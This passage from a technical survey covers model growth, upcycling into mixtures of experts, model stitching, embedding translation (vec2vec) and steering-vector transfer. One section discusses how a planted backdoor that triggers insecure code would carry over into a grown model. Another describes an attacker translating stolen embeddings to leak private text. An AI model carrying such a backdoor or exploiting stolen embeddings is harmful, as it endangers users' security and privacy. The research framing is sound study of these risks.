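If a unit is copied exactly, the two copies stay identical when training resumes. Suppose the correct output in the example is 21, so the network's answer is too high by 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for an outgoing weight is the error times the unit's activation, which is 5 for both $h_2$ and $h_3$. The gradient for the incoming weights is the error times the outgoing weight times the input, or (2, 4) for both. Because the two units receive the same updates at this step and every later one, the network's three hidden units can only do what two can.

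Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, prove the stronger result that a model widened by exact copying computes the same function as the small model throughout training, provided both see the same data and the learning rates and other optimizer settings are suitably rescaled. In the example with plain gradient descent, the rescaling halves the learning rate for the copies' outgoing weights and doubles it for their incoming weights.

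Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copies, so the larger model only approximately reproduces the smaller one. They note that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also make the copies differ. Ma and colleagues scale the noise with the model's width so that it neither vanishes nor overwhelms the inherited weights in very wide networks. Gesmundo and Maile's method avoids identical units from the start. Its new units can have random incoming weights, so they produce different activations and receive different gradients.

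Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, break the tie between original and copied weights without changing the model's function. Optimizers such as AdamW store running averages of past gradients for every weight. *SPARKLING* keeps these averages for the original weights and resets them to zero for the copies, so the same gradient produces different updates. It also temporarily raises the learning rate of the new weights. Copying the averages, or resetting all of them, left the weights tied together and gave a higher final loss.

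They tested the method on a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The small model had 2.6 billion parameters, and they doubled its width after 100 billion of the 200 billion training tokens. The table compares the grown models' average scores on 12 tests with those of models trained at full size for all 200 billion tokens.

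| What doubled | Parameters after growth | Training compute saved | Grown model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width inside each expert | 5.0 billion | 20% | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Width of the activations | 5.1 billion | 25% | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Both | 10.0 billion | 35% | 62.6 | 60.9 |

Plain copying scored 1.3 to 1.9 points lower than the full method. The grown models scored higher than models trained from scratch, but more than half of each lead comes from a single arithmetic test, and the grown models had slightly higher loss on the training text. A safer conclusion is that growing a model matched training from scratch while using less compute.

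### Giving up exactness

If the aim is to save compute, the large model need not start out computing exactly the same function as the small one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the small model's weights by 0.4, padded the matrices with zeros and added noise everywhere. This damaged the small model's function, but the enlarged models soon recovered. They reached a lower loss than models widened with Net2Net in tests with GPT-2-style models of up to 610 million parameters. They also beat training from scratch in tests of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

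The advantage was most reliable when the parameter count doubled, and beyond some growth factor training from scratch did as well or better. It also shrank as training went past 20 tokens per parameter. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) finds no general rule that favours departing from the smaller model's function over preserving it. Which widened model trains best depends on the training conditions and on how long the candidates are trained before choosing one.

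Another approach is to learn how to enlarge the weights. Net2Net's copying and halving is a linear operation, which we can write as

$$W' = L\,W R^\top$$

where $L$ and $R$ contain fixed numbers that say which units to copy and how to scale them. A method from 2023, which Mallik and colleagues describe, instead learns such a linear map over a few steps of training before the main training begins. It can also map the small model's layers onto a larger number of layers.

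#### Stacking trained layers

The simplest way to make a model deeper is to repeat its layers. A model with layers 1, 2, 3 can become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which researchers call stacking, or 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Neither arrangement preserves the original model's function, because each repeated layer changes the running sum again.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, compared repeating each layer in place with stacking a copy of all the layers after the original ones, when growing a mixture of experts from 3 to 6 billion parameters. Repeating layers in place worked better once the small model had trained on more than about 20 tokens per active parameter (one used to process a given token). In well-trained models, the weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones, and stacking breaks this pattern by putting a copy of the first layer after the last. *InfiX-V1*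 (2026), a technical report from InfiX AI, found no clear gain from repeating layers in place. Its model alternates between two kinds of attention layer, and stacking preserves that alternation.

InfiX AI grew that model in four steps during pretraining, to 209 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. To measure the benefit of added depth, the company compared grown and ungrown models in a separate series of experiments and fitted the loss $L$ as a function of training compute $C$:

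$$L_{\text{scratch}} = 2.426\,C^{-0.0597}, \qquad L_{\text{grown}} = 2.394\,C^{-0.0597}$$

The grown model needs about 20% less compute for equal loss ($(2.394/2.426)^{1/0.0597} \approx 0.80$), even counting the compute used to train the shallower model. InfiX AI also reports that its final model has roughly eight times as much capability per unit of compute as the next best model, but that figure also reflects the data and engineering, so it doesn't measure the effect of growth alone.

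Wang and colleagues grew a model with 17 billion parameters to 35 billion by doubling its layers, and then to 70 billion by doubling its experts. Its average score was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the 17-billion-parameter model. In their experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, growth was about as good as training from scratch, or slightly better, when they counted the earlier training too. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who already has a trained model.

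### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

A dense model uses its whole feed-forward block for every token. Upcycling converts it into a mixture-of-experts model by copying this block into every expert. All the experts then compute the same function $f$, so if the router selects two and gives them weights 0.7 and 0.3, the output is $0.7f(x) + 0.3f(x) = f(x)$. The conversion is exact as long as the weights of the selected experts add up to one.

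Many recent models use smaller experts, which makes it harder to reproduce the dense block's output exactly. If we split the dense block into halves $a$ and $b$, so that $f(x) = a(x) + b(x)$, and copy each half once, we have four experts. The router must select one copy of each half, since two copies of $a$ would leave out $b$. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) solves this by giving the router duplicated weights, so that an $a$ and a $b$ always have equal scores and are selected together. Each then gets a weight of one half, and doubling the experts' output restores $f(x)$. The training software in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) supports this kind of conversion.

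Identical experts also struggle to specialize, as *Marco-MoE* (2026) explains. *OLMoE* (2024) illustrates the drawback. It converted a dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and an equivalent mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the converted model after only 500 billion tokens. Earlier work had suggested that catching up would take almost five times as long. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) randomly resets part of each expert's weights to make the experts differ, which loses some of the inherited function. Its model with 5.9 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, using roughly a quarter of the training compute.

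### Traits the larger model inherits

Immediately after an exact expansion, the large model gives the same output as the small one for every input, so it has all of the small model's behaviours, wanted or not. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the small model that makes it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The expanded model has this backdoor from the start, even if its developer doesn't know about it. A student distilled from the small model on ordinary text may not learn the behaviour, because the phrase may never appear in that text.

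If a larger model inherits a backdoor from the smaller model it was grown from, only later training can remove it. Ordinary text without the trigger phrase gives no direct signal against the backdoor, so the behaviour might last. But training after growth often covers hundreds of billions of tokens and changes the weights the backdoor depends on, so it could also disappear by accident. A literature search found no experiment that measured a bias or a planted behaviour before and after growth. The mathematics shows that the larger model inherits the behaviour at the moment of expansion, but how long it lasts is an open question.

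The closest evidence comes from image classifiers whose size did not change. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), researchers planted a backdoor in the data for a first task, for instance by adding a small yellow square to some images and changing their labels. When they adapted the classifier to other tasks, it remained more sensitive to the planted feature on all of them than one first trained on clean data. This shows that a planted behaviour can survive training on new data, but adapting an image classifier is a much milder test than continuing to pretrain a language model.

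Approximate growth doesn't guarantee that the larger model starts with all of the smaller one's traits. When InfiX AI stacked its model's layers, the loss jumped, then fell below its earlier level before a 100-step warm-up had finished. This fast recovery suggests that most of what the small model had learned was still there. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if a rare behaviour disappeared. For dense-to-expert conversion, *SPRI* (2026) measured how far the converted models' output probabilities moved from those of the original. The earlier conversion methods it tested shifted these probabilities more than ordinary fine-tuning of the dense model did, and produced worse translations.

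Growing a larger model from a smaller one can save compute without passing on much behaviour, so a compute saving is poor evidence that any particular trait survived. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) reports large savings from starting with models that have one layer or none. A model with no layers has little beyond its token embeddings to pass on.

### Enlarging an adapter by the same rule

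If an exact expansion carries over the base model's behaviour, the same rule should work for a LoRA adapter trained on the small model. The algebra supports this. In Ma and colleagues' method, doubling the width repeats every entry of an activation. Let $D$ be the matrix that does this, so that $D$ turns (2, 0) into (2, 2, 0, 0). A weight matrix between two widened layers becomes $W' = \tfrac12 D W D^\top$. Applying the same rule to the adapted weights gives

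$$\tfrac12 D\,(W + BA)\,D^\top = W' + (DB)\left(\tfrac12 A D^\top\right)$$

The second term is again an adapter of the same rank. Its new $B$ repeats each row of the old one, and its new $A$ repeats each column with its values halved. For a film-tagging adapter with $A = (1, 0)$, the activation (2, 0) gives 2. The enlarged $A$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which also gives 2 for (2, 2, 0, 0). Expansion with zeros works similarly, except that the adapter needs the same corrections as the base weights. For example, an adapter for the key matrix must be scaled up by the same factor as the keys. In a dense-to-expert conversion, every expert needs its own copy of the feed-forward adapter.

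This is a deduction from the algebra, and it holds only while the large model still computes what the small one did. Noise added to make the copied units differ would make the adapter slightly inaccurate. Stacking would do more damage, because the repeated layers change the activations that the adapter takes as input. The developer would also have to publish which units the expansion copied, since Net2Net chooses them at random. Even after an exact expansion, further training changes the activations, as it did for the phone adapters that fitted poorly after a vendor's update. Developers usually enlarge a model to train it further, so even a perfectly expanded adapter could need retraining.

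## Translating between the internal representations of independently trained models

A model grown from a smaller one starts with the smaller model's axes, but independently trained models don't share axes, so averaging their weights usually fails. A developer can instead leave both models' weights unchanged and translate the activations passed between the models.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

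Model stitching runs an input through the early layers of network A, passes the result through a small connector and finishes the computation in the late layers of network B. If $A_{\le i}$ is the front of A, $B_{>j}$ the back of B and $s$ the connector, the stitched network computes

$$B_{>j}\big(s(A_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

Training adjusts only the connector and leaves both halves frozen. The connector is usually a linear map with an offset, which can undo a reordering of units or a rotation of the axes.

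*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the technique with AlexNet, an image classifier that mislabelled 43% of ImageNet photographs. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced its early layers with those of other networks. Without a connector, the error was over 99%. With a linear connector trained on ImageNet labels, the error depended on how many layers they replaced and what the other network had learned to recognize.

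| Convolutional layers replaced | Other network trained on ImageNet | Other network trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% |
| First three | 46% | 50% |
| All five | 50% | 65% |

The first layers seem to be interchangeable, while later ones are more specialized for the task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus network B's own error. For image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, the penalty was at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they joined the networks at.

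Stitching in early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. To check that the connector alone did not account for the stitched networks' accuracy, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network for the early layers. The penalty was then high, especially when most of the layers came from the untrained network.

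### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large language models from the same family with connectors that translate one model's activations into the other's. They ran the same text through both models and fitted each connector so that its output was close to the receiving model's own activation. They trained the connectors for both directions together, with a penalty if translating an activation there and back did not restore it. The table gives the average loss per token on web text, where lower is better.

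| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back | Small, to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

No stitched model beat the smaller of the two models it combined. The best one, stitched from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, roughly matched GPT-2 small. The Gemma pair, also stitched from the smaller model to the larger, had a perplexity of 27, compared with 12 for the smaller model alone.

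The last column shows that translation loses little information, since the small model works almost as well after its activations are translated into the large model's coordinates and back. But the large model's late layers work poorly with the same translated activations, perhaps because they depend on features that the small model never computes. The conditions also favour translation, because the models in each pair were trained on the same data.

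Where the models are cut makes a modest difference. *KLAS* (2026) joins the first blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to the last blocks of Llama 3.2 3B, and picks the cut where the two models' next-token predictions, read from their intermediate layers, are most alike. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a 1.4-billion-parameter model stitched this way scored 0.593 for word overlap with the reference answers, while a 1.6-billion-parameter model cut by counting layers scored 0.576. Word overlap is a weak measure because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

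### Describing an item by its similarity to anchors

Rotating a set of vectors changes their coordinates but not the angles between them. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, use this fact to do without a trained connector. They choose a fixed set of items, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then replace each item's vector $e_x$ with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors:

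$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_n})\big)$$

Suppose model A represents a text as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 2). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so the text's similarities to the anchors are 3/5 = 0.6 and 8/10 = 0.8. Model B has the same arrangement, but rotated by 90 degrees and twice as large. Its vector for the text is (−8, 6), and its anchors are (0, 2) and (−4, 0). The similarities are 12/20 = 0.6 and 32/40 = 0.8, so the text's representation in terms of the anchors is (0.6, 0.8) in both models.

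Other differences between the models do change the similarities. If model B instead doubled only the first entry of each of A's vectors, the text would be (6, 4), the first anchor would be (2, 0), and their similarity would rise to 0.83. Adding 1 to every first entry, rather than doubling it, would give 0.71. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalization steps inside networks to remove such shifts. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine with a whitened inner product. Whitening rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes the effect of stretching an axis.

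Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors trained on different text. They used 300 words as anchors and compared about 20,000 others. A word's original vectors in the two collections had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, which means they were unrelated. Its relative descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86, and its closest match in the other collection was usually the same word.

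A classifier trained on one model's relative descriptions can therefore work with another model's without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same kind of stitching between languages, with translated texts as anchors. But the receiving part must have been trained on similarities, whereas the later layers of an existing language model were trained on ordinary activations. The method also needs paired examples, since both models must process the same anchors or translations of them.

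### Translating embeddings without paired examples

A text encoder turns a passage into one vector, called an embedding. Search systems store these vectors and look for the ones closest to a query's embedding. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, consider an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the encoder. The attacker knows only something general about the texts, such as their language. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the stolen embeddings into the space of an encoder the attacker can use, without requiring any text embedded by both encoders.

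Matching two models' embeddings without paired examples is possible only if the two collections have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. If four topics lay at the corners of a square in both models, one square would fit on the other in eight equally good ways, but if the distances between the topics were all different, only one placement would fit. Earlier researchers used this idea to translate words between languages. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) describes a method that calculates how similar the words within each language are to one another and uses these similarities to start building a dictionary.

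#### A shared space and four kinds of loss

In vec2vec, each encoder has an input adapter $I$, which converts its embeddings into a shared latent space, and an output adapter $O$, which converts them back. A network $T$ between the adapters serves both encoders. In lightly adapted notation, the translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2 is

$$F_{12} = O_2 \circ T \circ I_1$$

and $O_1 \circ T \circ I_1$ should return an embedding to where it started. A reconstruction loss penalizes any difference between the result and the original.

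An adversarial loss makes the translations look like real embeddings. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translated embeddings from those the target encoder produced, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators do the same for the two encoders' vectors in the shared space. But this loss doesn't ensure that translations preserve meaning, because a translator could fool every discriminator while mapping the embedding of every text about cooking to a realistic embedding of a text about football.

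The cycle loss requires a translation there and back to restore the original:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_{21}(F_{12}(x)) - x \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_{12}(F_{21}(y)) - y \rVert^2$$

The cycle loss does not rule out this mistake either, because it is zero for a translator that swaps cooking and football in both directions. The last loss compares the dot products between pairs of embeddings, to make translated texts relate to each other the way texts in the target space do. Swapping cooking and football would put cooking far from wine and restaurants, which would increase this loss.

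Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time for one pair of encoders. The full method matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing any one of the cycle loss, the dot-product loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this to 0%.

#### Scores against the baselines

In their main tests, Jha and colleagues used five encoders: GTR (built on the language model T5), Granite (built on RoBERTa), and GTE, E5 and Stella (all built on BERT). For each pair of encoders, they trained a translator on two sets of a million passages, one for each encoder, with no overlap. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia.

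For testing, they translated embeddings of new passages and found the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space. The table shows how often the closest one came from the same passage. One baseline leaves the embeddings unchanged. The other, optimal transport, has an easier task because it is given both encoders' embeddings of the same passages and only has to match them.

| Translation | Correct matches, vec2vec | Correct matches, unchanged | Correct matches, optimal transport | Cosine similarity, vec2vec | Cosine similarity, optimal transport |
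|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GTR to GTE | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GTE to E5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The encoders built on BERT need no translation for this test, probably because their later training left BERT's axes largely unchanged. The evidence for vec2vec therefore comes from the 14 translations between encoders built on different models, where vec2vec matched 82% to 100% of passages and both baselines failed.

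The cosine similarities are much less informative. From GTR to GTE, optimal transport reached a similarity of 0.85 while matching almost nothing correctly. GTE's embeddings apparently all point in roughly the same direction, so even an average of many of them is close to the correct embedding.

#### Where the translation degrades

Translation accuracy depends on the kind of text. Translators trained on Wikipedia answers also worked on tweets, correctly matching 53% to 100% among 800 candidates for encoders built on different models. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% for GTR to E5 to 60% for Granite to GTR.

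CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, was also difficult. Translations into its space found the right passage at most 35% of the time, and those from GTE almost never did. The far larger Qwen encoder, with 4 billion parameters, was easier. Translations between it and GTE were about 90% correct in both directions, though with only 1,024 candidates to choose from.

The method also needs a lot of data. Jha and colleagues kept a million GTR embeddings and reduced the number of GTE embeddings. With 50,000 GTE embeddings, the translator still matched 81% of passages, but with 10,000 it matched 1%.

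Training is also unstable. Of 15 translators trained with different random seeds for a pair of encoders built on different models, only three reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. The main results come from the best of several runs. An attacker without paired texts could not measure accuracy and would have to recognize a good run in some other way. A full run usually took one to seven days on a GPU.

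A translated embedding can match the correct text and still lose some of its content. Jha and colleagues tried to recover the content of 50 emails from their translated embeddings. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that up to 80% of the results leaked at least some information. In a stricter test on medical records, they listed the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each translated embedding. For encoders built on different models, the list included a correct description for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when they used the target encoder's own embeddings.

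### What a successful stitch proves

A stitched network's high accuracy may come from training the connector rather than from any similarity between the two networks. Hernandez and colleagues saw an early sign of this in *Model Stitching* (2022), where small image networks reached unexpectedly high accuracy. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu built cases where the networks could not have learned the same thing.

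Researchers trained one network to classify patches of plain colour and another to read grey handwritten digits. They used a connector to join the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, and trained the connector on colour patches, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer where they tried joining the two, although no image contained a digit. They also joined a photograph classifier to a birdsong recognizer, and the combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with up to 88% accuracy. Even random vectors worked, provided they formed a separate cluster for each class.

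Linear algebra explains why. Let $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ be the centres of ten clusters in network A's activations, and let $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ be activations that network B assigns to ten different classes. If the centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors with hundreds of entries almost always are, there is a matrix $M$ with

$$c_k M = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The connector can therefore map each cluster to any class, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they added noise that made the clusters overlap. The stitched colour network has not learned to read digits, so high accuracy alone does not show that a skill has transferred from one network to another.

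A more flexible connector can make it easier to stitch together models that haven't learned the same features. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that small nonlinear connectors generally work better than linear ones between large vision models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nonlinear connectors between models that predict how a scene will change after an action. Several stitched pairs could still plan well, but that result alone doesn't show that the two models had learned the same features.

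Bansal and colleagues used an untrained front network to measure how much the connector can learn on its own. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same control. This control does not address Smith and colleagues' objection, because a network trained on an unrelated task often produces neat clusters and an untrained one doesn't.

A stricter approach trains the connector without labels to match network B's own activations on the same input, as Chen and colleagues did for language models. The digit network's activations for red and green patches differ from its activations for a 0 and a 1, so this training does not push the connector to turn colours into digits. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) warns that this approach can be too strict, because it also penalizes differences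 that network B's later layers ignore.

One control for stitching tests whether two networks ignore the same features. Researchers start with random pixels and adjust them until network A's activation nearly matches its activation for a real image. If the real image shows a coloured digit and A responds only to colour, the new image may have the right colour but no digit. They train the connector between the networks to reproduce network B's output on these generated images, then test it on ordinary ones. The connector works if B relies on the same features as A, because B's outputs on the generated images still fit the originals. If B relies on digits instead, those outputs are misleading training targets and the stitched network does badly. In experiments with image classifiers, this control exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

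This objection applies less to the vec2vec results. Smith and colleagues' connector learned from labels which colour to send to which digit, but vec2vec had no labels or paired examples from which to learn an arbitrary assignment. It also had to find individual passages among thousands, which is much harder than lining up ten clusters. This is good evidence that text encoders arrange meanings in a common way.

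### From sentence embeddings to generative models

That evidence may not apply to the activations of models that write text. Developers train text encoders to place passages with similar meanings close together, and an embedding is the encoder's final output. A generative model's activations change at every layer and token, and its later layers must be able to compute with them. Matching a translated embedding to the correct passage does not test whether later layers could use a translated activation. The experiments on generative models described here also use paired activations, which makes translation easier than in vec2vec.

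Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted linear maps from five teacher models to four smaller students, mostly from different families, using the activation at the last token of each question. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The table shows averages over all 20 pairs at three quarters of each model's depth.

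| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map with offset | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Same, fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Rotation only | −0.56 | −1.29 |

Their summary gives higher averages, of about 0.50 and 0.40. The shuffled pairs show that the maps capture a real correspondence, but by the table's scores they leave most of the variation unexplained. Rotations fail here, whereas McCann found that copies of Pythia-70m differ by a rotation, possibly because those copies had the same architecture. Rotations also fail partly because they keep an uncertain prediction at full length, while regression can shrink it towards the average, so a rotation gets a negative score when the correspondence is weak.

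The maps did not transfer between kinds of questions. Those fitted on TruthfulQA had an average $R^2$ of −3.83 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, and those fitted on GSM8K scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the two kinds of reasoning in separate parts of their activation space. A simpler explanation is that the maps had too little data. Each TruthfulQA map was fitted on only about 570 questions, while the activations of a model like Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, which leaves the map undetermined in many directions, including some that arithmetic may need.

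They also replaced a student's activation with a teacher's translated activation while the student was answering. Among questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, this corrected 14% to 50% of the student's answers on TruthfulQA and 8.5% to 43.3% on GSM8K, depending on the pair. These are the best results from 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair, and they don't account for correct answers that the replacement would have made wrong. How well a map fitted was almost unrelated to how many answers it corrected, with a correlation of about −0.07.

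## Reusing steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features in another model

A steering vector is a single direction, so moving one trait to another model only requires a map that translates that direction accurately, not the entire activation. A developer who has found a useful vector in a small model could then map it to a larger one instead of searching again.

### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

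Bello and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models' activation vectors have different lengths (2,304 and 3,584), but the models belong to the same family and share a tokenizer, so they split any text into the same tokens.

The idea behind their Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis is that two models with the same tokenizer and training data describe a text with the same features at the same strengths $c_j$, and differ only in the vectors $s_j$ and $t_j$ that stand for each feature:

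$$h_S = b_S + \sum_j c_j s_j, \qquad h_T = b_T + \sum_j c_j t_j$$

A linear map translates the source's activations into the target's if it sends every $s_j$ to $t_j$. This is demanding because a model has many more features than its activations have entries, so some feature vectors must be linear combinations of others. If the source's vector for "puppy" is the sum of its vectors for "dog" and "young", the same must be true in the target.

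Bello and colleagues took steering vectors from contrasting prompts in the small model. They fitted the map between layer 20 of each model, using 10 million tokens of general text. Layer 20 is three quarters of the way through the small model but halfway through the large one. They added the mapped vector to the large model's activations at every token. In one example, the unsteered 9B model continued a sentence with a prediction about "a new religion", but with a vector for dogs from the 2B model, it wrote about a dog-catcher.

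For a broader test, they used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as narcissism, and the other doesn't. The score for a question is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and then with the mapped one, and the average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across traits.

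These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a mapped vector that did nothing could also produce them. Suppose the unsteered model scores −3, 0 and 3 on three questions, and its native vector adds 2 to each score. A mapped vector with no effect leaves the scores at −3, 0 and 3, which correlate perfectly with −1, 2 and 5. Bello and colleagues also report small squared differences between the mapped-vector and native-vector scores, but their results table doesn't show how far the native vector moved the scores, which readers would need to know to tell whether the mapped vector worked.

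Their formula for the mapped vector, $vM + p$, also wrongly includes the map's constant offset $p$, which cancels out for a steering vector. As a result, part of the mapped vector is the same for every trait.

Steering vectors can fail to transfer even between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a test of transferring vectors that steer between languages from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. For Bulgarian and English, the 2B model's own vectors worked in 31% of cases and the transferred vectors in 1%. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text generally transferred better.

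### Native vectors and random vectors

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes, so a researcher who claims a transfer needs to show that a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect. Syed (2026) ran this control after mapping a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. According to the summary in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), the mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

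The other comparison is with a vector found in the target itself, which shows how much steering could achieve there. Armstrong and colleagues combine the measurements in a recovery score:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{mapped}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E$ is the measured behaviour, and $E_0$ is its level without steering. If a trait appears in 10% of answers without steering, 60% with the native vector and 50% with the mapped one, recovery is 80%. But if a random vector raises the rate to 45%, most of that recovery is not specific to the trait. Recovery can exceed 100% because a native vector is only an estimate from a limited number of prompts.

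The recovery score is useless when the native vector is weak. In a study of steering between architectures published in August 2026, Agarwal concluded that transfer succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports win rates over 20 ordered pairs of models: 71.0% for transferred vectors, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The transferred vectors' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The formula above would give a recovery of 230%, but only because the native vectors gained just 2.3 points over the baseline. Pinto's figures provide little support for the idea that steering transfers between architectures, though they don't contradict it.

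The result of a comparison can also depend on the steering strength. Pinto compared a vector's effect on the same model in chat and in agent tasks, where the model uses tools over several turns. For Llama 3.1-8B, the effect in agent tasks was 0.07 times the effect in chat at one strength and 1.11 times at another. Comparing a mapped vector with a native one at a single strength could be just as misleading, so it is safer to test a range of strengths.

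### Using the output embeddings as the map

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted the map without running any text through the models. They took 100,000 rows of the unembedding matrix, each a vector for one token, from two models with the same tokenizer, and used least squares to fit a linear map from one set to the other. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle layers.

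A map fitted on the output matrix also works on vectors added at earlier layers, which is surprising. A suggested explanation is that each layer adds to a running sum, so part of a vector added early is still present at the end. The model computes the logit of token $i$ as the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector $u_i$. Ignoring the changes made by later layers, adding $v$ to the activation adds $v \cdot u_i$ to the logit. A steering vector therefore raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction.

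The mapped vector promotes the same tokens only if the angles between token vectors are similar in both models. Suppose the source's vectors for "wait" and "now" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the steering vector is (2, 0). It adds 2 to the logit of "wait" and nothing to that of "now". If the target's token vectors are the same pair rotated by 90 degrees, the map rotates the steering vector as well, and the effect is unchanged. If the target's token vectors are instead (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a linear map still fits both tokens perfectly and leaves the steering vector at (2, 0), but the vector now promotes both words, adding 2 to the logit of "wait" and 1.6 to that of "now".

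Lee and colleagues checked this condition by computing the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens and correlating the results between models. The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 family and for the unembeddings of Llama 3. They were low for Gemma 2 and for the separate matrix that the larger Llama 3 models use for input tokens. A map fitted on activations may still work when output embeddings match poorly, and Bello and colleagues fitted such a map for Gemma 2.

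With Llama 3, Lee and colleagues moved vectors for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model. The mapped vectors mostly followed the same trend as native ones over a range of strengths. In GPT-2, subtracting a mapped vector for toxic language usually reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting a native one. The tokens closest to the vectors also make sense. In the 3B model, reversing a late-layer vector for immediate rewards gives a direction near "wait", "delay" and "future", and the version mapped from the 8B model lies near "Wait" and "waiting". The steering results are better evidence than the Gemma correlations because they show the native effect over a range of strengths. However, Lee and colleagues did not test random vectors or transfer between model families.

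### Step-by-step reasoning across families

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can transfer this direction to another model. Their main example is solving arithmetic problems step by step.

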